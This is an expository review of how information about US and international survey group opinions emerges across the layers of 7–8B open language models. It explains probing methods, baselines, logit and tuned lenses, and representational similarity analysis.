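# Opinion and Value Information Across the Layers of Language Models

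## Transformer layers and surveys of opinion

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its training text includes much of what people have written about guns, religion, immigration and work, so a researcher can ask the model how a social group would answer a survey question and compare the reply with the group's actual survey answers. The replies are often inaccurate. Researchers who looked inside such models found more information about group opinion than appeared in the replies. This information builds up from one processing step to the next, fastest around the middle. The work draws on survey research and on interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Most of it uses surveys of adults in the United States and open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

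### One prompt through 32 layers

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with a prompt about a respondent who lives in the South of the United States. The question is how likely it is these days that a woman will miss out on a job or promotion while a man with equal or weaker qualifications gets one. Options A to D run from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely", and E is a refusal. The prompt ends just before the answer letter.

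Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, is a convenient model to run the prompt through. Like most language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one structure but have different weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each. At this point, the vector for "South" is the same regardless of the other words in the prompt.

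Context comes in through the attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It scores how well each earlier position (and the current one) matches the current position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give an equation for this which, in slightly simplified notation, is

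$$a_{\ell,h}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{\ell,h}\, x_{\ell-1}(j)$$

Here $x_{\ell-1}(j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the previous layer, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and the matrix $W_{\ell,h}$ determines what head $h$ of layer $\ell$ copies and in what form. Attention heads are the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In the survey prompt, the model produces the answer letter from the last position alone, where the vector initially represents only the prompt's final token, perhaps a colon. The word "South" can therefore affect the letter only if attention heads carry information about it to that position, either directly or through the positions in between.

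The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block comes after the attention heads and transforms each token position separately. In Llama 3 8B, it expands the 4,096 numbers at each position to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this block as a kind of memory, in which each intermediate unit responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector when that pattern is present.

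Neither the heads nor the MLP block replaces the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact and gave the running vector the name residual stream. For a single position, and in the form that Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, use, layer $\ell$ performs the update

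$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{\ell,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\Big(x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{\ell,h}\Big)$$

The vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything added by the attention heads and MLP blocks in the first 20 layers. Whatever an early layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it, so it makes sense to ask at which layer a piece of information first appears and which component added it.

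After layer 32 the model has to turn the final vector, $x_L$, into a prediction. The unembedding is a matrix that holds one vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and

$$P(\text{next token} = v) \propto \exp(u_v \cdot x_L)$$

Before applying this formula, the model normalises $x_L$ to a standard size. Llama 2, for example, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. Strictly, the $x_L$ in the formula is the normalised vector. A similar normalisation comes before each attention and MLP block. Kim and colleagues leave all of these steps out of their equations for simplicity, as many papers do.

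The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Dividing the probability of "A" by that of "B" gives

$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \exp\big((u_A - u_B) \cdot x_L\big)$$

so the split between the two answers depends on the normalised vector along one direction only, out of 4,096. Five answer letters need at most four directions. The rest of the vector has room for a good deal of information about Southern opinion that has no effect on the relative probabilities of the letters. Whether it holds any is an empirical question.

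### Comparing models with different numbers of layers

Language models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare them by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, but a fifth of the way through the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80, and about an eighth of the way through the largest version, which has 126. Models of similar size can also differ. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32 layers for Mistral-7B and 28 for Gemma-7B.

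Comparing layers by relative depth works well if a deeper model is a stretched version of a shallow one, which is only partly true. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied how the prediction of the next token forms across the layers of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divided the layers into three phases, which took up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. The middle phase grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last grew slowly or hardly at all. If the last phase always took six layers, a relative depth of 0.85 would fall inside it in a 32-layer model but before it in a 64-layer one. The problem is small among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which have about 32 layers each, but larger when comparing late layers of a small model with those of a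 large one.

### Group answer distributions and where they come from

The other half of the comparison is the survey. A group answer distribution gives the shares of a social group's respondents who chose each answer option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, define it for a question $q$ and a set of respondents $H$ as

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h F(h,q)$$

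where $F(h,q)$ marks the option that person $h$ picked and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. With equal weights this is a simple count. Survey organisations usually supply unequal ones, which give more say to kinds of people who are scarcer in the sample than in the population.

Most of the data in this field come from the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), recruitment starts with a letter to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's address file. Pew then weights the answers to match national benchmarks, including those for age, education, race, religion, party and past vote. The August 2026 survey had 5,166 respondents and a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points, or 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. The response rate was 3% after counting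 everyone who declined at an earlier stage of recruitment, so the results depend heavily on the weights.

Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of these polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with answer distributions for 60 demographic groups. Later papers often use a subset of about 500 questions on which groups disagree strongly. Suh and colleagues found this subset too small for training, so they built SubPOP, which has 3,229 questions from other waves of the same panel and 133 from the General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago. SubPOP covers 22 groups, including Southerners, Republicans, people with household incomes under $30,000, and Muslims. Each group is defined by a single trait, so the dataset has no answer distributions for groups that combine traits, such as Black Republicans in the South.

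For other countries, the usual source is the World Values Survey, which has given a standard questionnaire to national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2020, reached over 129,000 people in 77 countries and societies (World Values Survey, *WVS-7 New Data Release is available for downloading now!*, 2020). Studies of model layers use it less, and results about American groups may not hold for whole countries.

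These distributions are inexact, which limits how well any model can score. In one Pew wave that Suh and colleagues tabulate, Hindus, Muslims and atheists each made up less than 1% of respondents. The researchers estimated the noise by repeatedly resampling the original respondents and measuring how much the resulting distributions differed from the originals. Once a model matches the survey as closely as these resamples do, the data can show little further improvement.

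### Knowledge of opinions, stances and values

In this field, opinion knowledge is information inside a model that can be used to predict how a group's answers are distributed. It concerns other people's opinions and can be checked against survey data. Like a pollster, a model may have accurate information about what both conservatives and liberals think of gun control.

Some work studies a model's own stance rather than a group's, so no survey gives the correct answer. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) elicits this stance with prompts such as one in which a news reporter stops the model on the street and asks for its opinion on a proposition. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues built a benchmark of models' preferences, opinions and beliefs. "Opinion" may not be the right word, however. Santurkar and colleagues use it for brevity, but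 say that they regard language models only as reflecting the opinions of the people who shaped them, not as having their own.

Values are broader and more stable than opinions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, describe values as the ethical and cultural beliefs that guide behaviour over time, whereas opinions are the kind of view a timely poll captures. When researchers look for a representation of security or benevolence inside a model, they usually want to know whether its vectors distinguish text that expresses that value from text that does not. The vectors could make this distinction perfectly without containing any information about how many Southerners put security first.

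Ma and colleagues propose to study attitudes, opinions and values together. That is reasonable for a review of what models say, but it would be a mistake in a study of where these appear in a model, since there is no reason to assume that all three appear at the same layer. They are also easy to confuse, because a single survey item can measure more than one of them. The question about jobs and promotions measures a default stance when it is asked without the line about the South. Adding the line is supposed to make it measure knowledge of Southerners, but if the line has little effect on the model's answer, the researcher still measures the default stance and mislabels it as that knowledge.

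Suh and colleagues found signs of this. In the survey data, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The answers of Llama-2-7B, an earlier Meta model, showed no such pattern when the prompt named different education levels.

### Reading answers from the outside

Until recently, researchers studied opinion knowledge only through a model's output. Santurkar and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2023. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the OpinionQA questions, measured the probability of each answer letter as the next token, left out the refusal option, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. To make a model respond as a member of a particular group, they answered an earlier survey question in the prompt as a member would, added a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member.

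They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one. This is the smallest total, over all the probability moved, of the amount moved times the number of steps it moves along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. They preferred it to KL divergence, a common measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, because survey answers have an order. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that predicts "A fair amount" is less wrong than one that predicts "Not at all".

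On most topics, the models' default answers differed from those of the US public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. Tuning on human feedback made the models match the public less well overall and moved their answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Ada, a small model without such tuning, scored 0.811 with very conservative respondents and 0.798 with liberals. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. Naming a group in the prompt improved the match slightly for most models but removed none of these gaps.

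Those models are now old, but open models of the size that later studies examined internally did no better on this test. On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.173 between Llama-2-7B's answers and those of the groups. Spreading the probability evenly over all the options gives 0.178, and resampling the human respondents gives 0.031. The model's answers therefore contained almost no information about the groups' opinions.

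Fine-tuning on SubPOP, which means further training on its questions and survey answers, reduced the distance to 0.106. The model also improved on age groups, which were absent from the training data, closing about 45% of the gap between its earlier answers and the resampling bound. Perhaps the model already had much of the relevant information before fine-tuning and learned to use it in its answers. But training on thousands of survey questions also teaches a model new things about public opinion, and answer probabilities alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

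Model outputs are also not a very steady measure. Ma and colleagues review studies in which a different prompt changed the result, and others in which the most probable answer letter disagreed with the text the model then wrote. Researchers have continued to study outputs. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that models match the opinions of only a few countries well, and that asking in the language of a country's own questionnaire improves the match more than existing steering methods do. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, conclude from the mixed results that anyone who wants to use simulated respondents should run quality checks first.

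Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to study the internal activity of language models. Kim and colleagues predicted the ideology of members of the US Congress from the activity of single attention heads. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) forecast national elections from internal vectors and found that this was sometimes more accurate than using the models' answers. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, were the first to look for the answer distributions of survey groups in internal vectors. They used probes, small models that learn to predict the survey shares from these vectors while the language model stays fixed.

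## How researchers measure what a layer contains

If a probe accurately predicts a group's answers to questions it was not trained on, its input vector contained information about the group's opinions. Most of what researchers know about opinion information in layers comes from such probes. Two other methods, comparing distances between groups and applying the unembedding at earlier layers, measure slightly different things.

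### Training a probe at every layer

Jahanparast and colleagues ran prompts much like the one about Southerners and promotions through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Each prompt named one of 22 groups and asked one question. For group $g$ and question $q$, they recorded the residual stream after each layer $\ell$ as a vector $x_\ell^{gq}$ of 4,096 numbers.

Their probe is a multinomial logistic regression. It has one weight vector $\theta_k$ for each answer option $k$, and it predicts that the share of the group choosing option $k$ is

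$$\hat\pi_{gq}[k] = \frac{\exp(\theta_k \cdot x_\ell^{gq})}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\theta_{k'} \cdot x_\ell^{gq})}$$

This is the softmax function. The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. The unembedding turns the last vector into token probabilities in the same way, but its vectors $u_v$ come from the model's training, while the researcher fits the $\theta_k$ to survey data. A probe can therefore use directions that have no effect on the answer letters.

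With two options, the probe's output depends only on the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, which is a single direction. The probe uses that direction for every question, even though the first option may be "favour" in one and "very likely" in another. It can only work on a new question if the vector already represents, in a format shared across questions, how popular the first option is with the group.

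The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and the test questions did not appear in the training data. Otherwise, a probe trained on Midwesterners' answers to the promotion question could do well on Southerners' answers by identifying the question and reusing the answers it was trained on.

The researchers trained two probes for each layer, one for questions with two options and one for questions with three. That makes 64 probes for a model with 32 layers, each with only 8,192 or 12,288 weights. Plotting the average error on the test questions against the layer number gives a depth curve. Nonlinear probes scored almost the same, with an average difference in KL divergence of 0.005.

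### Why a fall in KL divergence needs a baseline

The error in these studies is usually the KL divergence between the true shares $\pi$ and the predicted shares $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \hat\pi) = \sum_k \pi[k] \log \frac{\pi[k]}{\hat\pi[k]}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that 70% of a group chose the first of two options and 30% the second, and that the model's answer probabilities are 95% and 5%. The divergence is

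$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.95} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} \approx -0.214 + 0.538 = 0.324$$

A blind guess of 50/50 gives

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.236 - 0.153 = 0.082$$

The guess cuts the error by 75% without using any information about the group, the question or anything else. KL divergence heavily penalises a prediction that gives little probability to an answer many people chose, so an overconfident model scores badly even when it correctly predicts the majority answer, as it does here. A probe that only made the predictions less extreme would therefore appear to improve greatly on the model's answers.

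A fall in KL divergence therefore means little without a baseline. A probe that predicted 65/35 in this example would have an error of about 0.006. The informative comparison is with the blind guess's error of 0.082 rather than the model's 0.324.

A probe's score can be judged high or low only by comparison with something else. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, illustrates this with an invented score of 87.8. Some studies it reviews use a copy of the model with random weights as the baseline. Probes can extract a fair amount even from such a copy, since its vectors still depend on the words in the prompt. Belinkov also recommends an upper bound, which for surveys could be the agreement between the original sample and resamples of it. For group opinions, the most demanding baseline is a group-blind one, which predicts a group's answers from other groups' answers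 to the same question.

### Reading a depth curve

Here is an invented depth curve for a model with 32 layers, where the best baseline has a KL divergence of 0.080:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 23 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the probe | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

Lower error in this table means that the probe can read more opinion information from the layer. The *onset* is the first layer where the probe beats the baseline by more than sampling noise, which is layer 8 here. The *steepest rise* is where the score improves most per layer, between layers 10 and 12. The *plateau* is where the score no longer changes by more than noise, from layer 14 onwards. The *peak* is the layer with the best score, layer 23.

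The peak is the easiest of these to report and often the least useful. Layer 23 scores only 0.002 higher than layer 14, a difference that another sample of questions could reverse. Reporting only the peak would place opinion knowledge at a relative depth of 0.72, although nearly all of it was readable at 0.44.

Jahanparast and colleagues write in their abstract that knowledge of opinions "emerges rapidly in the middle layers". This could mean that the score starts to improve at an early layer, or that it takes few layers to level off once it starts improving. The second reading fits the words better, and a simple measure of it is the number of layers over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its total improvement. In the table this takes about six layers, from 8 to 14, or a fifth of the depth. If the score improved by the same amount at every layer, it would take about four fifths of the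 depth.

The depth curve shows at which layers a simple probe at the last position can read the answer distribution. The model as a whole gains no information about the prompt from layer to layer, because the words "South" and "promotion" are there from the start and later layers compute everything from the vectors of earlier ones. The vector at the last position does gain information, as attention heads copy it in from other positions. Before the first layer, no probe could tell two groups apart at the last position. A linear probe would miss information stored in a more complicated form, so a drop in late layers would not prove that the model had erased anything.

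### Comparing distances between groups

Another way to study a layer is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that tests whether groups with similar opinions also have similar vectors. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) used Pew's data and Mistral-7B to apply it to 169 groups that combine two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

The method needs two tables of distances. For the survey side, Robbani took the Wasserstein distance between the answers of groups $i$ and $j$ and averaged it over the set $Q_{ij}$ of up to 300 questions that both had answered:

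$$D^{\text{survey}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|} \sum_{q \in Q_{ij}} \mathrm{WD}\big(p_i^{(q)}, p_j^{(q)}\big)$$

For the model side, Robbani gave the model a short description of each group without any survey question, recorded the activations at the last token, and computed the cosine distance $D^\ell_{ij}$ between each two groups, which depends on the angle between their vectors. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables, counting each pair of groups once:

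$$\rho_\ell = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\{D^{\text{survey}}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^{\ell}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Robbani calls this score "fidelity", though "geometric fidelity" is less ambiguous. Suppose the survey distances are 0.30 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.20 between Republicans and independents, and 0.12 between Democrats and independents. If the model's distances for the same pairs are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Swapping the last two model distances lowers the correlation to 0.5. The correlation depends only on the order, so the two sets of distances can have different scales.

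This procedure involves no training, so it cannot learn the task itself. Belinkov classes it as a probe without parameters and recommends such methods where possible. However, cosine distance depends on the whole vector, whereas a trained probe can pick out the few directions that matter. In the residual stream of Mistral-7B, the groups' vectors all point in nearly the same direction, which leaves only small differences to compare. At layer 17, the median cosine distance between two groups was 0.10.

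Similar wording can also produce a good score. Robbani's prompts differ only in the words for the traits, and groups with similar names, such as neighbouring levels of education, often have similar opinions. When Robbani replaced the language model with a small sentence encoder, the correlations with the survey distances still ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 depending on the traits, with the highest for education and income. A raw correlation of 0.6 on those traits is therefore weak evidence that the model contains any information about opinions. Robbani also reports correlations that control for the similarity of the words.

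Geometric fidelity describes an average over hundreds of questions, so a high value would not mean that a probe could predict answers to a particular question. A model could correctly place evangelicals far from atheists without containing any information a probe could read about how either group answers a question on immigration.

### Reading middle layers through the unembedding

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no survey data at all. It applies the model's own unembedding to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

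$$P_\ell(v) \propto \exp\big(u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

For a survey prompt, a researcher can take the probabilities of the answer letters at each layer and rescale them so they add up to 1, as Santurkar and colleagues did with the final output. This gives a provisional answer at each layer.

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these sequences approach the final answer fairly steadily, but in other models they often make no sense. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no plausible predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens was also biased towards some tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction distribution differed from that of the final output by 4 to 5 bits of KL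 divergence. For comparison, a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

One reason the logit lens can work poorly in early layers is that a feature may lie along different directions at different layers, while the unembedding matches only those of the last layer. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens as very informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish in the early layers, whose vectors may hold information at right angles to the directions the unembedding uses.

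Belrose and colleagues repaired much of this with the tuned lens. It passes each layer's vector through a trained linear map before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens therefore estimates what the model is about to answer, which can differ from what a probe could find. In the 70/30 example, a perfect tuned lens at layer 20 would give 95/5, the model's final answer, even if a probe at the same layer could recover 70/30.

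*What do your logits know?* (2026), by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, shows how much information can be lost between the residual stream and the answer. The researchers gave images to three vision-language models, asked whether a certain object was present, and trained probes on several stages of the computation. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly every image property tested, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. The final scores for "yes" and "no" held mainly information that changes the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image, but the tuned-lens scores for those two words retained much of what was in the residual stream. The study did not test opinions, but survey answers pass through the same kind of bottleneck, so a probe may find a great deal at a layer where the logit lens finds nothing.

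### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can score well by learning the task itself, regardless of what the language model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech labels applied to each word, using vectors from ELMo, an older language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and trained the probes again. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

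A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second was much better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the layer contains. This is a strong reason to use linear probes.

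Another of their results is more worrying for depth curves, because it shows that the choice of score can change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because a word's identity is easier to read there.

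*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions the comparison with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation and the task looks nothing like language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label in every sentence. The criticism is fair, although Belinkov cites later work in which the alternative from that paper gave almost the same results. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that the information is absent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, it leaves open what the probe has used.

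Belinkov doubts that the control of giving words random labels extends easily to properties of whole sentences. This doubt may also apply to a group's answer distribution, which is a property of a whole prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more suitable design. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

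The survey version would shuffle the answer distributions among the groups within each question. A probe trained on the shuffled data could still learn how people in general answer, so the difference in performance between it and a probe trained on the real data would measure knowledge of the groups. Testing on new questions does not isolate that knowledge, because the same 22 groups appear in training and testing.

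The choice of data can mislead in a similar way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the examples that aren't politicians are random words, the probe may detect people in general, since few random words refer to a person. Similarly, if all groups roughly agree on a set of survey questions, a probe can do well with information about the questions alone.

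### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe with a good baseline shows only that information is available, and the model may not use it. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing and reviews experiments that changed models' vectors to test whether the models used the information. In one, researchers used a probe to adjust the vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so it did use what the probe had found. In another, researchers removed grammatical information that probes could read easily, and the model's word predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

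A depth curve cannot show whether the model uses its opinion knowledge, or at which layer. Testing that requires an intervention such as activation patching. Robbani also used this method on Mistral-7B, and the results did not correspond to geometric fidelity.

### Choosing the best of many locations

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. The heads, the residual stream and the MLP blocks gave Robbani 1,089 places to measure. With so many places, the best one will score well by luck.

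To find out how high a correlation chance alone can produce, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data, which destroys any real connection with the model. Robbani then recomputed the correlation for all 1,024 heads, kept the highest, and repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times. The highest correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the pair of traits. One shuffle in twenty gave a value above a threshold of 0.34 to 0.46, again depending on the pair. Noise alone can therefore produce a correlation of 0.4 when a researcher picks the best of 1,024 heads, though the same correlation would be respectable for a head chosen in advance.

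To avoid inflating the score, researchers can choose the best head on one part of the data and score it on another. Robbani chose the best head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth, and separately chose it on half of the groups and scored it on the other half. For combinations of race and religion, these corrections lowered the best head's correlation from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

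Choosing the best of 32 layers carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since neighbouring layers have similar vectors and so offer fewer independent chances of a high score by luck. Researchers can guard against this by using validation questions to pick the layer and reporting its score on the test questions. To compare depths, Robbani also averaged the correlation over all the heads in a layer. This avoids selecting individual heads but dilutes any signal that only a few of them carry.

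## How knowledge of group opinions builds up across the layers

Using probes, Jahanparast and colleagues found little information about a group's answers in the early layers. The amount rose substantially from about layer 10 to layer 15 of 32, then stayed level through the last layer.

### Questions and prompt formats

The size of the study is a little uncertain. A machine-generated summary of Jahanparast and colleagues' paper gives 321 questions, or 7,062 prompts across 22 groups, but also lists 603 two-option and 679 three-option questions for training and testing the probes. If the larger counts are right, a two-option probe had about 420 questions for training and 120 for testing. All the groups share these questions, so the score at each layer depends on roughly 120 different questions rather than thousands of independent cases, and small bumps in the curve mean little.

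The researchers named the group in the three ways Santurkar and colleagues used: an answered question (QA), a short biography (BIO) or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group (PORTRAY).

The prompt format can change a model's answers considerably. When Suh and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.138 with QA and 0.209 with PORTRAY, which is worse than a uniform guess (0.178). The probes outperformed the model's answers in all three formats, so their advantage does not come from one poorly worded prompt.

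### The rise between layers 10 and 15

The abstract confirms a rapid rise in the middle layers, but the layer numbers come from the summary. The rise runs from layer 10 to layer 15, at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.47. It therefore happens just before the halfway point and covers about a fifth of the model's depth.

Probe performance is flat after layer 15. Probes on the residual stream after layer 32 did as well as the best probes at any layer, so the information is still there when the model applies the unembedding. Jahanparast and colleagues therefore looked to the unembedding to explain why their probes matched the surveys 52–66% better than the model's answers did.

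All three models have 32 layers, so it is unclear whether the rise depends on layer number or relative depth. Testing an 80-layer model could settle this. If the rise depends on relative depth, it should come at about layers 25 to 38 rather than 10 to 15.

Linear and nonlinear probes scored nearly the same in the layers that predict best, which suggests that those layers encode the answer shares linearly. This may not be true in layer 6. If a nonlinear probe did better than a linear one in early layers, part of the steep rise would come from the model converting information it already had at the last position into a form that a linear probe can use.

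Jahanparast and colleagues also ran tests on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built from the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys outside the United States. All their prompts were in English, so it is unknown whether the results hold in other languages.

### Knowledge of the question or of the group

The depth curve reflects information about both the question and the group, so it could rise steeply and stay high even if the vectors contained almost nothing about how Southerners differ from everyone else.

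Robbani found that linear probes on Mistral-7B predicted the answers of a group absent from their training data less accurately than a group-blind baseline did. For groups defined by age and party, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.133 for the baseline and 0.211 for the probes. For groups defined by education and income, it was 0.135 for the baseline and 0.234 for the probes.

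The baseline uses other groups' real answers to the question it predicts, an advantage that a forecaster of a new survey would not have. But Robbani also tested whether the probes ranked the groups correctly on each question. A probe on all of layer 11 reached rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07, while sampling noise in the surveys would have allowed 0.81 to 0.86. The probe gave almost no usable information about which groups agreed more with a given statement.

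This is a serious but not decisive objection to reading the depth curve as a measure of knowledge about groups. Layer 11 is near the start of the steep rise, and a probe at layer 15 or 20 might do better. Robbani's groups also combine two traits, so many are small and their survey answers are noisier than those of the 22 broad groups. Running the group-blind baseline and the ordering test at every layer on Jahanparast and colleagues' data would show how much of the rise reflects knowledge about groups.

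Geometric fidelity gives a separate view of group information. Robbani averaged it over all the attention heads in each quarter of Mistral-7B's layers:

| Traits that define the groups | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Religion and party | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
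| Race and party | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Race and ideology | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Race and religion | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

All six correlations rise from the first quarter to the second, which contains layers 10 to 15. From the second quarter to the last, they change by no more than 0.06. The pattern resembles the probes' curve, but the rise is much gentler. Some of the correlation in the first quarter probably comes from similar wording.

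### Vectors that spread out and then contract

A flat curve in the upper layers seems to conflict with a result in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026). They gave four instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the profiles of 500 simulated respondents and recorded the vector at the last token after each layer. The 500 vectors formed compact clusters in the lower layers, spread out in the middle layers, and contracted into dense clusters again in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues call this contraction "diversity collapse" and describe it as different social identities becoming hard to distinguish.

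Their evidence is a series of plots and a measure of dispersion. The plots use kernel principal component analysis, which projects high-dimensional vectors onto two dimensions. The measure is the average distance from each vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Both show how far apart the vectors are, whereas a probe's score depends on whether some direction separates them reliably.

The simplest case is a layer whose vectors are shrunken copies of those in an earlier layer, $x' = s\,x$ with $s = 0.1$. All distances fall by 90%. But a probe with weights $\theta' = \theta / s$ gives

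$$\theta' \cdot x' = \frac{\theta}{s} \cdot s\,x = \theta \cdot x$$

and its predictions are exactly the same as before.

Contraction can also remove variation unrelated to the groups. Suppose that two groups are centred at $+1$ and $-1$ along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, and that the language of the prompt adds a standard deviation of 10 along another. The typical distance from the centre is about 10. In a later layer, the groups are centred at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the language effect has shrunk to 1. The typical distance is now 1.1, a fall of 89%, but the group averages are still four within-group standard deviations apart. A linear probe would therefore separate the groups as well as before, even though a plot would show the points collapsing toward the centre.

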